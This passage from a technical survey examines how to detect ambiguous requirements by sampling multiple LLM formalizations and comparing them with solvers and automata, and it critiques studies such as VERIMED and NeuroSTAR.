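| Inclusive and exclusive | 33°C and 40°C |
| Inclusive and half-open | 33°C |
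| Exclusive and half-open | 40°C |

Five formulas make ten pairs. The two inclusive formulas agree, as do the two exclusive ones, so 2 of the 10 pairs agree. The formulas form three groups, and the requirement is flagged with 33 and 40°C as witnesses.

A solver returns only one solution per query, so comparing the inclusive and exclusive readings might produce 33°C but not 40°C. The engineer can find the other temperature by adding "T is not 33" to the query and running it again. Repeating the query for each value is impractical when two readings differ over a range, but the formula "A and not B" still describes every value in that range. In the temperature example, it simplifies to "T = 33 or T = 40".

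### Scoring the disagreement

A yes-or-no flag can't distinguish four matching formulas and one exception from five different formulas, but a score can. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced a score called semantic entropy to measure how uncertain a language model is about a factual question. The method samples several answers, groups those that imply each other, and calculates the entropy over the groups. "Paris" and "It's Paris" fall into one group, so the difference in wording doesn't count as uncertainty.

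Kuhn and colleagues used a smaller language model to decide which answers imply each other. With formulas, the solver can decide this exactly. If p is the share of samples in a group, the entropy is minus the sum of p log p over all groups. The temperature example has shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2:

−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.05 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Five samples can produce only seven different scores:

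| Group sizes | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 4, 1 | 0.50 |
| 3, 2 | 0.67 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.95 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.05 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.33 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.61 |

Kuhn and colleagues' original version also uses the probability the model assigns to each answer. Because these probabilities aren't available for some models, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tested a version that uses only group sizes, as in the calculation above, and found that it performed about as well.

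An engineer who doesn't have time to review every flagged requirement can use the score to decide which to look at first. Some evidence suggests that entropy is better for this than counting groups. When Kuhn and colleagues compared a wrong answer with a right one, the wrong answer had the higher entropy 77% of the time on one set of questions and 83% on another. The corresponding figures for the number of groups were 66% and 79%. However, these tests were about factual errors, so they are only indirect evidence that entropy would rank ambiguous requirements well.

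The score also ignores how much a difference matters. It is lower when a single formula differs from the rest by letting a pump run during an alarm than when the formulas split evenly over the exact end of a temperature range. Farquhar and colleagues give an example from question answering in which "1998" and "1 October 1998" fell into separate groups, although either answer was probably good enough. An equivalence check is just as strict, because it treats two formulas as different even if they differ at only one temperature.

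The score also doesn't show how the formulas differ, so it isn't enough to work out what to ask the user. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, studied a rule that all methods in a "stage" (a deployed version of a web interface) must have logging enabled. Ten formalizations fell into four groups, with an entropy of 1.846 bits, or 1.28 nats. The difference between the two largest groups simplifies to "the stage has no methods", so the user needs to decide whether an empty stage complies. The witnesses and difference formulas are therefore worth keeping along with the score.

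### The chance of missing an ambiguity

If every sample happens to use the same reading, the procedure misses the ambiguity. Suppose a requirement has two readings, and the model produces one with probability q and the other with probability 1−q. All N independent samples use the first reading with probability q^N, and all use the second with probability (1−q)^N. These outcomes can't both happen, so the chance of a miss is their sum:

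P(miss) = q^N + (1−q)^N

| Share of samples with the rarer reading (q) | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 30% | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

Hall and Eiers use five samples. This is enough when the model splits fairly evenly between two readings, but it misses most ambiguities where the model uses one reading 90% of the time. An engineer would need 29 samples to have a 95% chance of catching such an ambiguity, or about 300 if the rarer reading appears only 1% of the time.

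Five matching formulas are therefore weak evidence that a requirement is clear. Even a reading that the model produces 45% of the time will be missing from about one in 20 sets of five formulas.

The value of q depends on the model and the prompt, and may differ greatly from the share of people who would choose that reading. Half the clinicians might read a requirement in a way that almost never appears in the model's formalizations. Semantic entropy has the same weakness in question answering. Farquhar and colleagues point out that it detects errors that vary between samples, but not errors that a model makes consistently because of its training data.

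Taking more samples also makes translation errors more likely to appear. If 2% of formulas contain an error that changes their meaning, the procedure will flag 10% of clear requirements with five samples and 33% with 20. Ignoring any group with only one formula reduces these false alarms. With 20 samples, the rate falls to 6% at most, because at least two errors must occur and they must match to form a group. However, the chance of catching a reading with q = 10% also falls, from 88% to 61%.

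### Ways to get different formulas

The simplest source of variation is the model's randomness, which engineers control with a setting called temperature. At 0, a model almost always picks the most likely next word, so repeated calls give nearly identical formulas. Hall and Eiers set it to 1.0 for this reason. A higher setting makes the output more varied but also less accurate. In Kuhn and colleagues' tests on trivia questions, entropy predicted wrong answers best at an intermediate setting of 0.5. The best setting for formalization may be different, and an engineer can look for it by trying several on requirements already known to be clear or ambiguous.

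Using different models helps when each has a strong default reading. Suppose one model chooses the inclusive range 99% of the time and another chooses the exclusive range 99% of the time. One sample from each would reveal the ambiguity 98% of the time, while five samples from either model alone would reveal it only 5% of the time. *NEUROSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses two models at two temperature settings each. The benefit is smaller if the models learned the same default from similar training data. A weaker model can also cause false alarms by making more translation errors.

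Another option is to paraphrase the requirement before each call, since models are sensitive to wording. Moore and Shah (2026) found this sensitivity in *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing*, which tested translations of mathematical statements into the proof languages Isabelle and Lean 4. When they replaced the original statements in one benchmark with paraphrases by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the share of Claude's Lean translations that compiled on the first attempt rose from 37% to 47%, while GPT-4o-mini's share fell from 10% to 7%. They didn't check whether the formulas were logically equivalent, so the results don't show how often the formulas' meaning changed.

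Paraphrasing a requirement to detect ambiguity is risky because the paraphrase can change the meaning. If a model rewrites "within 33 to 40°C" as "at least 33°C and at most 40°C", the paraphrase keeps only the inclusive reading. Other paraphrases could introduce an ambiguity that the original didn't have. An engineer can check for such changes by formalizing each paraphrase several times. If the formulas agree within each paraphrase but differ between paraphrases, the rewording may have caused the difference, and someone should compare the paraphrases with the original.

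Finally, a single prompt can ask for several distinct readings. This can reveal a reading that the model would rarely choose by default, but it also pushes the model to invent differences. When Acar and Goldweber drew ten independent samples for each of 64 rules about cloud systems, the formulas for 31% of the rules fell into more than one group. In a larger test that used one prompt to ask for ten distinct formalizations, the share was 86%. They attribute much of the extra diversity to the prompt, although the larger test also included altered versions of the rules and left out the background information.

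The entropy means little with such a prompt, because the group sizes no longer show how often the model would choose each reading. The readings may also vary in only one respect. Acar and Goldweber saw this with the rule "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated". A prompt for stricter and looser versions produced a sequence from strict to loose, but no alternatives based on different security mechanisms. They got such alternatives by prompting separately for two kinds of network. For the dialysis range, a model might list every combination of endpoints without varying whether the range limits the setting or the measured temperature.

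Repeated sampling is a reasonable default because the group sizes are meaningful and the prompt doesn't encourage the model to find a problem. A second model is the most useful addition, especially for requirements where the first model's formulas all agree. Prompting the model for distinct readings suits the few requirements where a missed ambiguity would be dangerous and someone has time to discard implausible readings.

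### The number of samples and the cost

Sampling N formulas for a requirement takes N model calls but produces N(N−1)/2 pairs to compare, and each pair needs two solver queries. Five formulas make 10 pairs, and 20 make 190. For the 64 dialysis requirements that Hall and Eiers tested, going from five samples to 20 would increase the model calls from 320 to 1,280 and the pairs from 640 to 12,160.

Most of these comparisons are unnecessary. If A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C, so a new formula needs comparing with only one member of each existing group. When all 20 formulas agree, this takes 19 comparisons instead of 190. Kuhn and colleagues use the same shortcut, which loses no information because the group sizes determine how many pairs agree. Solver queries on short formulas are usually fast, and Hall and Eiers ran theirs on an ordinary workstation, so the model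 calls are likely to be the main expense.

An engineer can make fewer model calls by sampling in stages. Five samples are enough to find the requirements for which the model often produces formalizations that are not equivalent, and only the rest need 15 more. If the engineer just needs to flag a requirement, sampling can stop as soon as two formalizations differ in meaning, although this may miss other readings.

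Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 answers were often enough, and Farquhar and colleagues used ten for most of their tests. Those numbers were enough to predict factual errors, but the miss probability is a better guide to how many formalizations are needed to catch rare readings of a requirement.

### Comparing formulas about order in time

For a requirement about the order of events, a witness must be a trace, which lists the value of every variable at each successive moment. One dialysis requirement, simplified here, tells the software to stop the blood pump if the pressure in the line returning blood to the patient falls below a limit. If "low" means that the pressure is below the limit and "stopped" means that the pump is not running, three possible formulas are:

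- At once: always (low → stopped)
- Next step: always (low → next stopped)
- Eventually: always (low → eventually stopped)

Software can compare the formulas by turning each one into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states. The automaton reads a trace one moment at a time, changes state according to fixed rules, and accepts or rejects the trace at the end.

Both automata start in an accepting state and move to a rejecting state if the pressure is low while the pump is running. The automaton for "at once" then stays in the rejecting state, while the one for "eventually" returns to the accepting state when the pump stops.

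To find a trace that "eventually" permits and "at once" forbids, the software runs both automata on the same input as a single difference automaton, which serves the same purpose as the query "A and not B". It looks for a path that ends with the "eventually" automaton accepting and the "at once" automaton rejecting. The shortest such path has two moments. At the first, the pressure is low and the pump is running, so both automata move to their rejecting states. At the second, the pressure is normal and the pump has stopped, so only the "eventually" automaton returns to accepting.

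The opposite search finds nothing, because a pump that stops at once also satisfies "eventually". Two traces are enough to separate all three formulas:

| Trace (pressure low only at the first moment) | At once | Next step | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running, stopped | forbids | permits | permits |
| Running, running, stopped | forbids | forbids | permits |

Saha and colleagues compare each formula with all the others at once. For each formula, they build one automaton for the traces that only it permits and another for the traces that it forbids but at least one other formula permits. For N formulas, this takes 2N difference automata, while comparing every pair in both directions takes N(N−1). With 20 formulas, that is 40 automata instead of 380. If all the automata are empty, the formulas are all equivalent. If not, the engineer still has to compare individual formulas to sort them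 into groups of equivalent formulas.

A difference automaton may accept infinitely many traces, so Saha and colleagues select a few. For short requirements, they list the accepted traces with up to five moments, then choose at most five that together use as many of the automaton's transitions as possible. For long driving laws, they raise both limits to ten. Two formulas might differ only on longer traces, so an engineer should check equivalence on the automaton itself and use the selected traces to explain any difference.

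### When an exact check isn't available

Some formal languages have no convenient equivalence check. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) translates comments in Java programs into conditions that the program can check while running. The system generates five candidates and discards any that don't compile. A test generator then compares two candidates by searching for a case where they give different results. For a method that inserts an element into a list, it found that two candidates differ when the inserted element is null, Java's value for "no object". Such a case proves that the candidates aren't equivalent, but a failed search doesn't prove that they are.

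ClarifySTL, a tool by Fang and colleagues, handles requirements with exact times. One example requires a signal to decrease "for the next 30 seconds" if another signal exceeds 0.2 between 10 and 150 seconds. The 30 seconds could start when the second signal first exceeds 0.2 or fall anywhere in the longer period. After its detector flags a requirement as ambiguous, the tool generates several formulas and translates each back into ordinary language. A language model then compares these translations with the original requirement to find what needs clarifying.

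Comparing formulas by translating them back into natural language works for any logic that the model can read and write, but the translation can lose the difference between them. For example, a model could describe both the inclusive and exclusive temperature formulas as "between 33 and 40°C". A solver or automaton is safer where it can do the comparison.

### Disagreements that the variable list hides

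The shared variable list makes comparison possible, but it also fixes what the words in the requirement refer to. Suppose the only temperature variable for the dialysis machine is T. The range could limit either the temperature setting or the measured temperature, but both readings produce the formula 33 ≤ T ≤ 40. Because the formulas are identical, the solver can't detect this ambiguity, which is the more serious one in the requirement.

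If the setting and the measurement have separate variables, the same two interpretations give different formulas. A setting of 37°C with a measured temperature of 40.5°C would then satisfy one formula but not the other. But whoever writes the list of variables has to think of the distinction first.

Hall and Eiers encountered this limit when they introduced a defect into each of their 64 requirements. One defective version came out equivalent to the original because the variable list couldn't represent the difference. Saha and colleagues had a similar problem with a Virginia law on aggressive driving, which covers speeding, following too closely, ignoring lane markings and other behavior. Their list included a single true-or-false variable for aggressive driving, and the resulting formula required only that this variable always be false. Any two formulas that use the variable in the same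 way are equivalent, even if the models that wrote them would classify different behavior as aggressive.

As a precaution, the model can propose its own variables for each requirement in several separate calls before it sees the shared list. If one call proposes "temperature setting" and another "measured fluid temperature", the engineer can add both to the list. A person has to compare these descriptions because the solver can't. The prompt can also tell the model to report any word that doesn't match a variable instead of using the closest one.

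### Differences that the logic can't express

The choice of logic can also hide a disagreement. Hall and Eiers' formulas describe the machine at a single moment, so they can only approximate requirements such as "the blood pump stops and remains stopped" with conditions on its current state. In such a logic, "stop the pump at once" and "stop the pump eventually" both become low → stopped, so the solver finds no difference even if the formulas came from different readings of the requirement.

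Temporal logic distinguishes these two readings but can fail to distinguish others. A Virginia law requires drivers to pull over for an emergency vehicle "as quickly as traffic and highway conditions permit". Saha and colleagues' system formalized this with *eventually*, which also permits a driver to stop much later. If every sample uses *eventually*, the formulas agree even when the readings allow different delays.

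Words such as "until", "after", "within" and "remains" suggest that a requirement needs a logic that can represent time. For a short sequence of events, an engineer can keep the ordinary solver and give it a copy of each variable for every step, such as stopped_1, stopped_2 and stopped_3. This distinguishes stopping at once from stopping one or two steps later, but ten steps would turn the 85 dialysis variables into 850. If no available logic can express a distinction that the wording raises, the engineer should record it as untested and ask the user about it.

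## What disagreement has revealed and what it misses

In May 2026, Hall and Eiers published one of the few direct tests of whether comparing formalizations can find ambiguous requirements. They ran VERIMED on 64 requirements for the dialysis machine, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 formalizing each one five times. For 12 requirements (18.8%), the solver found that the formulas weren't all equivalent, so VERIMED flagged those requirements as ambiguous. The model then rewrote them, and VERIMED flagged none of the 64 when it repeated the comparison.

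### What caused the flags

Some of the flags point to real problems. One requirement sets an air volume limit of 0.2 mL for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min", and the next sets a limit of 0.3 mL for "200 to 400 mL/min". The model's formulas differed in how they treated a flow of exactly 200 mL/min. If both ranges include it, the requirements contradict each other by setting two different limits. If neither range includes it, no limit applies. The model produced four different formulas for each requirement, which matches the number of ways to include or exclude a range's two endpoints.

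VERIMED also flagged the temperature range, for which the model wrote two different formulas. A less obvious problem was in a requirement stating that bypass mode occurs when the fluid temperature goes beyond permissible limits and, after a semicolon, that the dialyzer is separated from the fluid. The separation could be a second action that the temperature must trigger, or just a description of bypass mode. The model wrote six different formulas for this sentence.

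At least one flagged requirement probably isn't ambiguous. The software had to "put the machine in bypass" and sound an alarm, and the rewritten version is almost identical but uses the phrase "activate bypass mode". Other parts of the study treat bypass mode, the bypass valve and the dialyzer's connection as separate facts, so the model may have used different variables for "in bypass" in different formulas. A clinician might find nothing unclear in the original.

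### Figures that don't fit together

Some of the published figures are inconsistent with taking five samples per requirement. Five formulas can form at most five groups, but the paper lists 14 groups for one requirement and six each for two others. These counts don't look like misprints, because the reported average of 1.59 groups per requirement is correct only if they are included. VERIMED probably compared more than five formulas for at least some requirements.

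The reported agreement is also too low. Hall and Eiers state that 44.0% of all pairs of formulas agreed before the rewriting. Five samples for each of the 64 requirements give 640 pairs. The 52 unflagged requirements account for 520 of those pairs, all of which must agree, so the figure should be at least 81%.

The confidence intervals suggest that the 44.0% and 100% figures come from different numbers of formulas. The interval around 44.0%, from 41.7% to 46.3%, is narrow enough to imply about 1,800 pairs, while the interval for the 100% agreement after the rewriting fits 640 pairs. The 44.0% figure may cover only the flagged requirements.

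The count of 12 flags is more trustworthy because the paper prints the text of all 12 requirements. But the rise from 44% to 100% doesn't fairly measure what the rewriting achieved. An engineer also can't estimate how many ambiguities the test missed, because the chance of a miss depends on the number of samples.

### How rewriting removed the disagreement

For each flagged requirement, VERIMED gave the model the number of groups, the semantic entropy and one formula from each group. It prompted the model to reword the requirement as little as possible until repeated formalizations agreed. The prompt didn't include the intended reading, and several of the model's changes affected what the machine must do.

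| Original requirement | Rewritten requirement | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The pump doses anticoagulant "at the set rate or set volume" | "at exactly the set rate" | Rules out dosing by volume |
| The blood pump "cannot be started anymore" | "cannot be started or kept running anymore" | A pump that is already running must stop |
| A separate sentence limits backward flow to 400 mL | The limit has three preconditions | A limit that could have applied at all times now applies only in one situation |
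| Bypass occurs when the temperature is beyond "permissible limits" | "below 33°C or above 40°C" | The dialyzer must disconnect at 40.5°C, although the alarm requirement applies only above 41°C |
| The temperature "parameter" must be within 33 to 40°C | The "setting" must be within the range, "inclusive" | The range limits the setting and includes both endpoints |
| The higher air limit applies from "200 to 400 mL/min" | It applies above 200 | The stricter limit applies at exactly 200 |

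The first requirement in the table had the most disagreement, with 14 groups. The model reached agreement by dropping one of the two alternatives, so a machine that dosed by volume would violate the revised requirement even though the original explicitly allowed it. The author may have used "or" deliberately to permit both methods.

The new temperature range is easier to defend. Both changes fit the rest of Mashkoor's document. The model also chose the more cautious air limit at 200 mL/min. But agreement among the new formulas is not evidence for any of these choices, because the formulas would have agreed just as well if the model had written "exclusive" instead of "inclusive".

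Hall and Eiers respond to this concern by noting that users review the final text, and they warn against using the results in safety-critical applications without independent expert review. Review can work only if the reviewer sees what the model removed. Someone who reads only "at exactly the set rate" sees a clear sentence and has no reason to ask about volume. The reviewer should see the original sentence next to the new one, along with a situation that a discarded formula would have permitted.

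Testing repeatedly until the formulas agree can also make the rewriting look more successful than it was. Suppose a rewrite changes nothing, and the model still uses a second reading 10% of the time. Five formulas would agree by chance in 59% of rounds. Over five rounds, the number VERIMED used for clarification, the requirement would pass at least once about 99% of the time. If the final count relies on the same formulas that decided when to stop, some of the 12 requirements may still be ambiguous to the model. Sampling a new, larger set of formulas for the final wording would avoid this.

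Another of Hall and Eiers's experiments shows how strongly solver feedback can steer a model. The model answered 65 questions about what the dialysis machine must do in a given state, and a solver checked the answers against the formulas. The model could retry rejected answers up to five times. Final accuracy was 55.4% without feedback, 80.0% when the feedback named the violated requirement, and 98.5% when it also included a concrete counterexample. However, the formulas determined which answers counted as correct, so if a formula had encoded the wrong reading of a requirement, the same feedback would have led the model to the wrong answer.

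### What round-trip checks can detect

All 64 dialysis requirements also passed a round-trip check, with up to five repair attempts. In this check, a model formalizes a requirement, translates the formula back into ordinary language, and formalizes the result. A solver then tests whether the two formulas are equivalent.

The check appears to have used the original requirements, because the same audit quotes one of the bypass requirements in its original wording. The 12 ambiguous requirements must therefore have passed too.

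This is possible because the check doesn't use the original sentence after the first step. Suppose the model formalizes the temperature range as 33 ≤ T ≤ 40 and translates the formula back as "at least 33°C and at most 40°C". The translation has only one reading, so the model writes the same formula again and the check succeeds. It would also succeed if the first formula had been 33 < T < 40.

A round-trip check can reveal an ambiguity if the back-translation repeats the unclear wording. If the model writes "between 33 and 40°C", its second formula might exclude endpoints that the first included. But a more precise back-translation would prevent this disagreement, so improving the translation makes the check less sensitive to ambiguity.

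*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tested the method on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the state's Parks and Wildlife Code. Before any repair, the first and second formalizations were equivalent for 45% to 66% of rules, depending on the model and the code. When they weren't, a model judged which step had caused the difference. Claude Opus 4.6 attributed it to the first formalization in only 25% of its diagnoses for traffic rules and 32% for wildlife rules, and to the back-translation or the second formalization in the rest. If these diagnoses are right, most failures did not come from how the model had read the original rule.

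Passing the equivalence check wasn't conclusive either. Amrollahi and colleagues used a separate language model to compare each original rule with its back-translation. When the formulas were equivalent, the model still classified about 16% of the pairs as unrelated or contradictory, compared with 28% when they weren't. This model is unreliable on legal text, so the percentages are rough. The researchers treat equivalence as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful formalization, because both formulas can omit the same condition.

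The round-trip check is more useful for finding translation mistakes. When Hall and Eiers applied it to 144 requirements for a pump that lets patients control their own pain medication, nine failed at first, for reasons that included missing "else" branches, omitted constraints and incorrect alarm values. All nine passed after one repair. An engineer looking for ambiguity should instead compare several formalizations of the original sentence.

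### When disagreement and ambiguity don't match

Comparing formulas can produce two kinds of error, a false alarm and a missed ambiguity:

| Requirement | The formulas disagree | The formulas agree |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Correct flag | Missed ambiguity, usually because the formulas share a default reading |
| Clear | False alarm, caused by a translation mistake or an omitted constraint | Correctly left unflagged, although all the formulas may share a mistake |

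The causes of a false alarm vary from one sample to the next. A model might reverse a comparison in one formula, omit an exception in another, or choose a different variable for the same thing. Such mistakes are more likely in long requirements. A reader can often spot them by comparing the formula with the requirement, because no reasonable interpretation of the requirement would produce that formula.

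Missed ambiguities are harder to notice because they produce no disagreement to inspect. They can occur when the formalizations share a default reading, or when the variable list or the logic can't express the difference between readings.

Hall and Eiers put a deliberate defect in each requirement, and the solver distinguished the altered requirement's formula from the original in 63 of 64 cases. This shows that an equivalence check detects most changes in meaning, but the test doesn't measure either kind of error. Checking the whole set for contradictions would have missed every defect, because all 64 altered sets were still consistent. One altered requirement required the machine to do the opposite of what it should do when the fluid was too cold.

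But a random translation mistake would also make the two formulas differ, and the test would count that as a success. To rule this out, Hall and Eiers could have formalized each unaltered requirement again and counted how often the two formulas differed. The 12 flags suggest that they would have differed in some cases.

### Why driving laws produce so much disagreement

Saha and colleagues found far more disagreement than Hall and Eiers did. Their system, NeuroSTAR, gets four formulas for every text, two from Gemini 3.5 Flash and two from Kimi K2.5. All four formulas were equivalent for 86.7% of the 98 robot instructions in a benchmark, but for only 25.0% of 108 sections of Virginia's driving law.

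Length alone could explain why the formulas disagree on three quarters of the legal sections, even if individual legal clauses are no more ambiguous than robot instructions. The legal sections average 273 words and the robot instructions nine. If a section behaved like 30 separate instructions, each with an 86.7% chance of agreement, the four formulas would agree on the whole section only about 1% of the time. With ten instructions, they would agree about 24% of the time. This calculation is crude, since much of a legal section is administrative text that the formula can leave out.

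The size of the vocabulary is another possible cause. The benchmark formulas use at most five true-or-false variables each, while the models formalizing the driving law had 352 to choose from. Two models that understand a section the same way may still choose different variables.

Researchers could separate these causes by splitting each section into single obligations and comparing the formulas for each one. They could also have people classify a sample of the disagreements as translation mistakes, variable choices or plausible readings. Saha and colleagues use disagreement to measure how hard a text is to interpret, which covers all three.

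### What the benchmark audit shows about ambiguity

Saha and colleagues also audited four standard benchmarks for translating sentences into temporal logic, which gives clearer evidence about ambiguity. One example is the instruction to go first to one place, "then proceed to AP2 and stay there", where AP2 is a second place. A strict reading forbids the robot from visiting AP2 before the first place, while a looser one allows an earlier visit as long as the robot later goes to both places in order and stays at AP2. Two of the benchmarks consistently count the looser formula as correct, but their sentences don't specify which reading to use.

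The researchers removed 60 sentences from these two benchmarks because the strict and loose readings gave different formulas. They also reworded seven sentences with unclear references, such as "there". NeuroSTAR's accuracy rose sharply:

| Benchmark | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Robot instructions | 87.8% | 96.4% |
| Synthetic sentences | 75.8% | 100.0% |

The percentages imply that the synthetic benchmark had about 95 sentences, of which the researchers removed about 46 as ambiguous. NeuroSTAR's errors before the removal, about 23 in total, all seem to have come from those 46 sentences, so it matched the official answer on about half of the ambiguous sentences and all of the clear ones. Most of its apparent translation errors were different readings of ambiguous sentences.

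AdaRule, a competing system, scored 78.9% on the synthetic benchmark before the removal, slightly better than NeuroSTAR. It learns translation rules from examples, so it could learn that loose readings score better on the benchmark. That would also give it a strong default reading, and its formulas would then agree on exactly the sentences an engineer should ask about.

The same data could show how well disagreement detects ambiguity. The four formulas disagreed on 13 of the 98 robot instructions, and the researchers removed about 14 of the 98 as ambiguous. The more these two sets overlap, the better disagreement is at detecting this kind of ambiguity, but the published results don't report the overlap.

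### Settling disagreements without a person

In NeuroSTAR, a model rather than a user judges whether each trace that separates the formulas fits the law. The four generators receive these judgments and each other's formulas, without the models' names, and try again. The process stops when all the formulas are equivalent, or when at least three need few corrections and the most typical one is close to another.

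This worked for 107 of the 108 sections. But Kimi K2.5, the model that judged the traces, had also written half the formulas, so it may favor its own default reading. The later formulas aren't independent either, because the generators were shown each other's work. As with VERIMED's rewriting, the final agreement shows that the models can settle on one formula, but not that the formula is right. If all four formulas agree at the start, no model judges them. Saha and colleagues accept the risk of a shared error because, in their tests, the generators were much more likely to all be right than to all be wrong.

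The researchers checked the results afterward. One of the 107 formulas was true in every situation, so it forbade nothing. For each of the other 106, software produced a short trace that the formula forbids, and two of the researchers judged whether the law forbids it too. A third settled any disagreements. They concluded that the law forbids 89 of the 106 traces (84%).

The other 17 cases show that formulas can fail a human check even after the models agree on them. The number of faulty formulas could be higher, because the raters saw only one forbidden trace for each formula. A formula that forbids one dangerous maneuver and wrongly permits another would pass. But some of the 17 formulas may be correct, because the raters rejected a trace whenever they were unsure.

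### Which signals predict a wrong formalization

Disagreement may be useful even when it doesn't indicate ambiguity, because it can warn of a mistake. *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to predict whether a formalization would lead a solver to the wrong answer. One signal was how often the solver gave the same answer for several formalizations of a question. Another was grammar entropy, which measures how much the formulas vary in structure. To calculate it, software breaks each formula into the grammar rules that produce it and measures how unpredictable the choice of rules is.

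The table shows how well each signal separated wrong answers from right ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. StrategyQA tests general knowledge, and ProofWriter tests deduction from stated rules. The last column gives the scores for a small model trained to combine many signals.

| Task and model | Solver agreement | Grammar entropy | Combined signals |
|---|---|---|---|
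| StrategyQA, o3-mini | 0.742 | 0.745 | 0.785 |
| StrategyQA, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.620 | 0.709 | 0.771 |
| ProofWriter, o3-mini | 0.712 | 0.930 | 0.989 |
| ProofWriter, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 0.736 | 0.538 | 0.763 |

No single signal was best everywhere. On ProofWriter, grammar entropy was excellent for o3-mini, with a score of 0.930, but barely better than chance for another model. The o3-mini result may be fragile, because almost all the published scores for that model on ProofWriter are multiples of 1/186, which is what two wrong answers and 93 right ones would produce. If there were only two errors to detect, the score is weak evidence of how well grammar entropy would work on new questions.

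A signal that predicts errors can't identify their cause. To illustrate their method, Ganguly and colleagues use the sentence "Everyone who studies math or physics and works hard will succeed," which is ambiguous because working hard could be a condition for both groups or only for those who study physics. Formulas that differ because of this ambiguity could have the same entropy as formulas that differ because of random mistakes, but an engineer should fix the mistakes and ask the user about the ambiguity.

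*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compared formalizations with reference formulas. A vote among five samples scored 0.863 at separating formalizations that matched the reference from those that didn't. A round-trip check scored only 0.578 on a different set. The two sets may differ in difficulty, but the gap supports repeated sampling over a round trip for this purpose.

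A formalization that differs from the reference isn't necessarily wrong. Singh and colleagues asked three Claude models whether 126 formalizations matched the original text. The models' majority verdict matched the solver's on 86% of the formalizations equivalent to the reference, but on only 49% of the others. Some of these others included a condition that the text stated but the reference left out. The researchers conclude that measuring agreement with what people intended will require a benchmark labeled by humans.

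### How independent the samples are

Comparing formulas works best if different attempts make different mistakes. Engineers once relied on a similar assumption in multiversion programming, where several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested it with 27 programs that students at two universities wrote from one specification. The programs were individually very reliable, but in a million tests, two or more failed on the same input 1,255 times, far more often than independent failures would have coincided. Some inputs were harder, and different programmers made similar mistakes on them.

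Repeated samples from one language model have even more in common than those students. Separate calls are statistically independent only in the narrow sense that one formula doesn't influence the next. The same model produces every formula, with the same training and default readings, so getting five matching formulas is more like asking one person five times than asking five people.

Comparing two models reveals fewer mistakes when the models tend to make the same ones. Suppose each model defaults to the wrong reading for 10% of requirements. If their mistakes are independent, both models are wrong on 1% of requirements. If their mistakes are identical, both are wrong on 10%, and the comparison reveals none of them.

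Measurements suggest the overlap is substantial. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions and other tasks. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across developers. These tests didn't involve formalization, so the overlap in default readings could be larger or smaller. An engineer can measure it by giving several models a few requirements with known ambiguities and counting how often they all choose the same reading.

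### The missing comparison with human readers

None of these studies compares its flags with disagreement among people who read the same requirements. Hall and Eiers count a requirement as ambiguous when the formulas differ, so every flag is correct by definition. Saha and colleagues had people check the final formulas, but didn't have them judge whether the texts that caused disagreement were ambiguous. Ganguly and Singh's studies measure wrong answers and differences from a reference. The precision and recall of these methods for detecting ambiguity are therefore unknown.

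A proper test would give each requirement to several people who know the field and ask them about concrete situations, such as whether the machine may accept a setting of exactly 33°C. Asking directly whether a sentence is ambiguous is less reliable, because a reader who sees only one meaning will say no even if a colleague sees another. The researchers would count how many requirements fall into each cell of the two-by-two table. To find missed ambiguities, they would have to include requirements that the tool didn't flag. They would also need some situations that don't come from differences between the formulas, because formulas that agree have no differences to use.

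The 64 dialysis requirements would be a useful start, but they are too few for precise results. If readers confirmed nine of the 12 flags, precision would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 47% to 91%. The two benchmarks that Saha and colleagues cleaned would be an easier first test, at least for ambiguity about the order of events. They contain 193 sentences, and researchers have already identified the 60 where a strict and a loose reading give different formulas.

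## Turning a disagreement into a question the user can answer

When two formalizations of a requirement disagree, a solver can show where the meaning is unclear, but only the user knows which meaning is right. In the dialysis example, the witness T = 33 leads to a question that a clinician can answer in seconds: "May the machine accept a setting of exactly 33°C?" A model that had only flagged the temperature range as possibly wrong might instead ask, "Could you clarify the temperature limits?"

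### An early version for programs

*ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) turns disagreements between short Python programs into questions. A model writes several programs from the same description, and the system runs them all on the same test inputs. If the outputs match, the system returns one of the programs without asking anything. Otherwise, it groups the programs by output and gives the model one from each group. The model works out which part of the description caused the difference and writes questions about it. The system then adds the questions and answers to the description, and the model writes the final program.

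One task description was for "a function to sort a list of elements". ClarifyGPT asked only whether the order should be ascending or descending. GPT-Engineer, which questions the user about every task, asked five questions, including one about the preferred programming language, although the description already included a line of Python.

On a benchmark of 427 problems, ClarifyGPT flagged 140 and asked an average of 2.85 questions about each. Ten people with Python experience answered the questions, with three people answering for each problem. With their answers, GPT-4 solved 80.80% of the benchmark, compared with 70.96% when it asked no questions and 73.77% with GPT-Engineer. The gain over asking no questions is about 42 problems.

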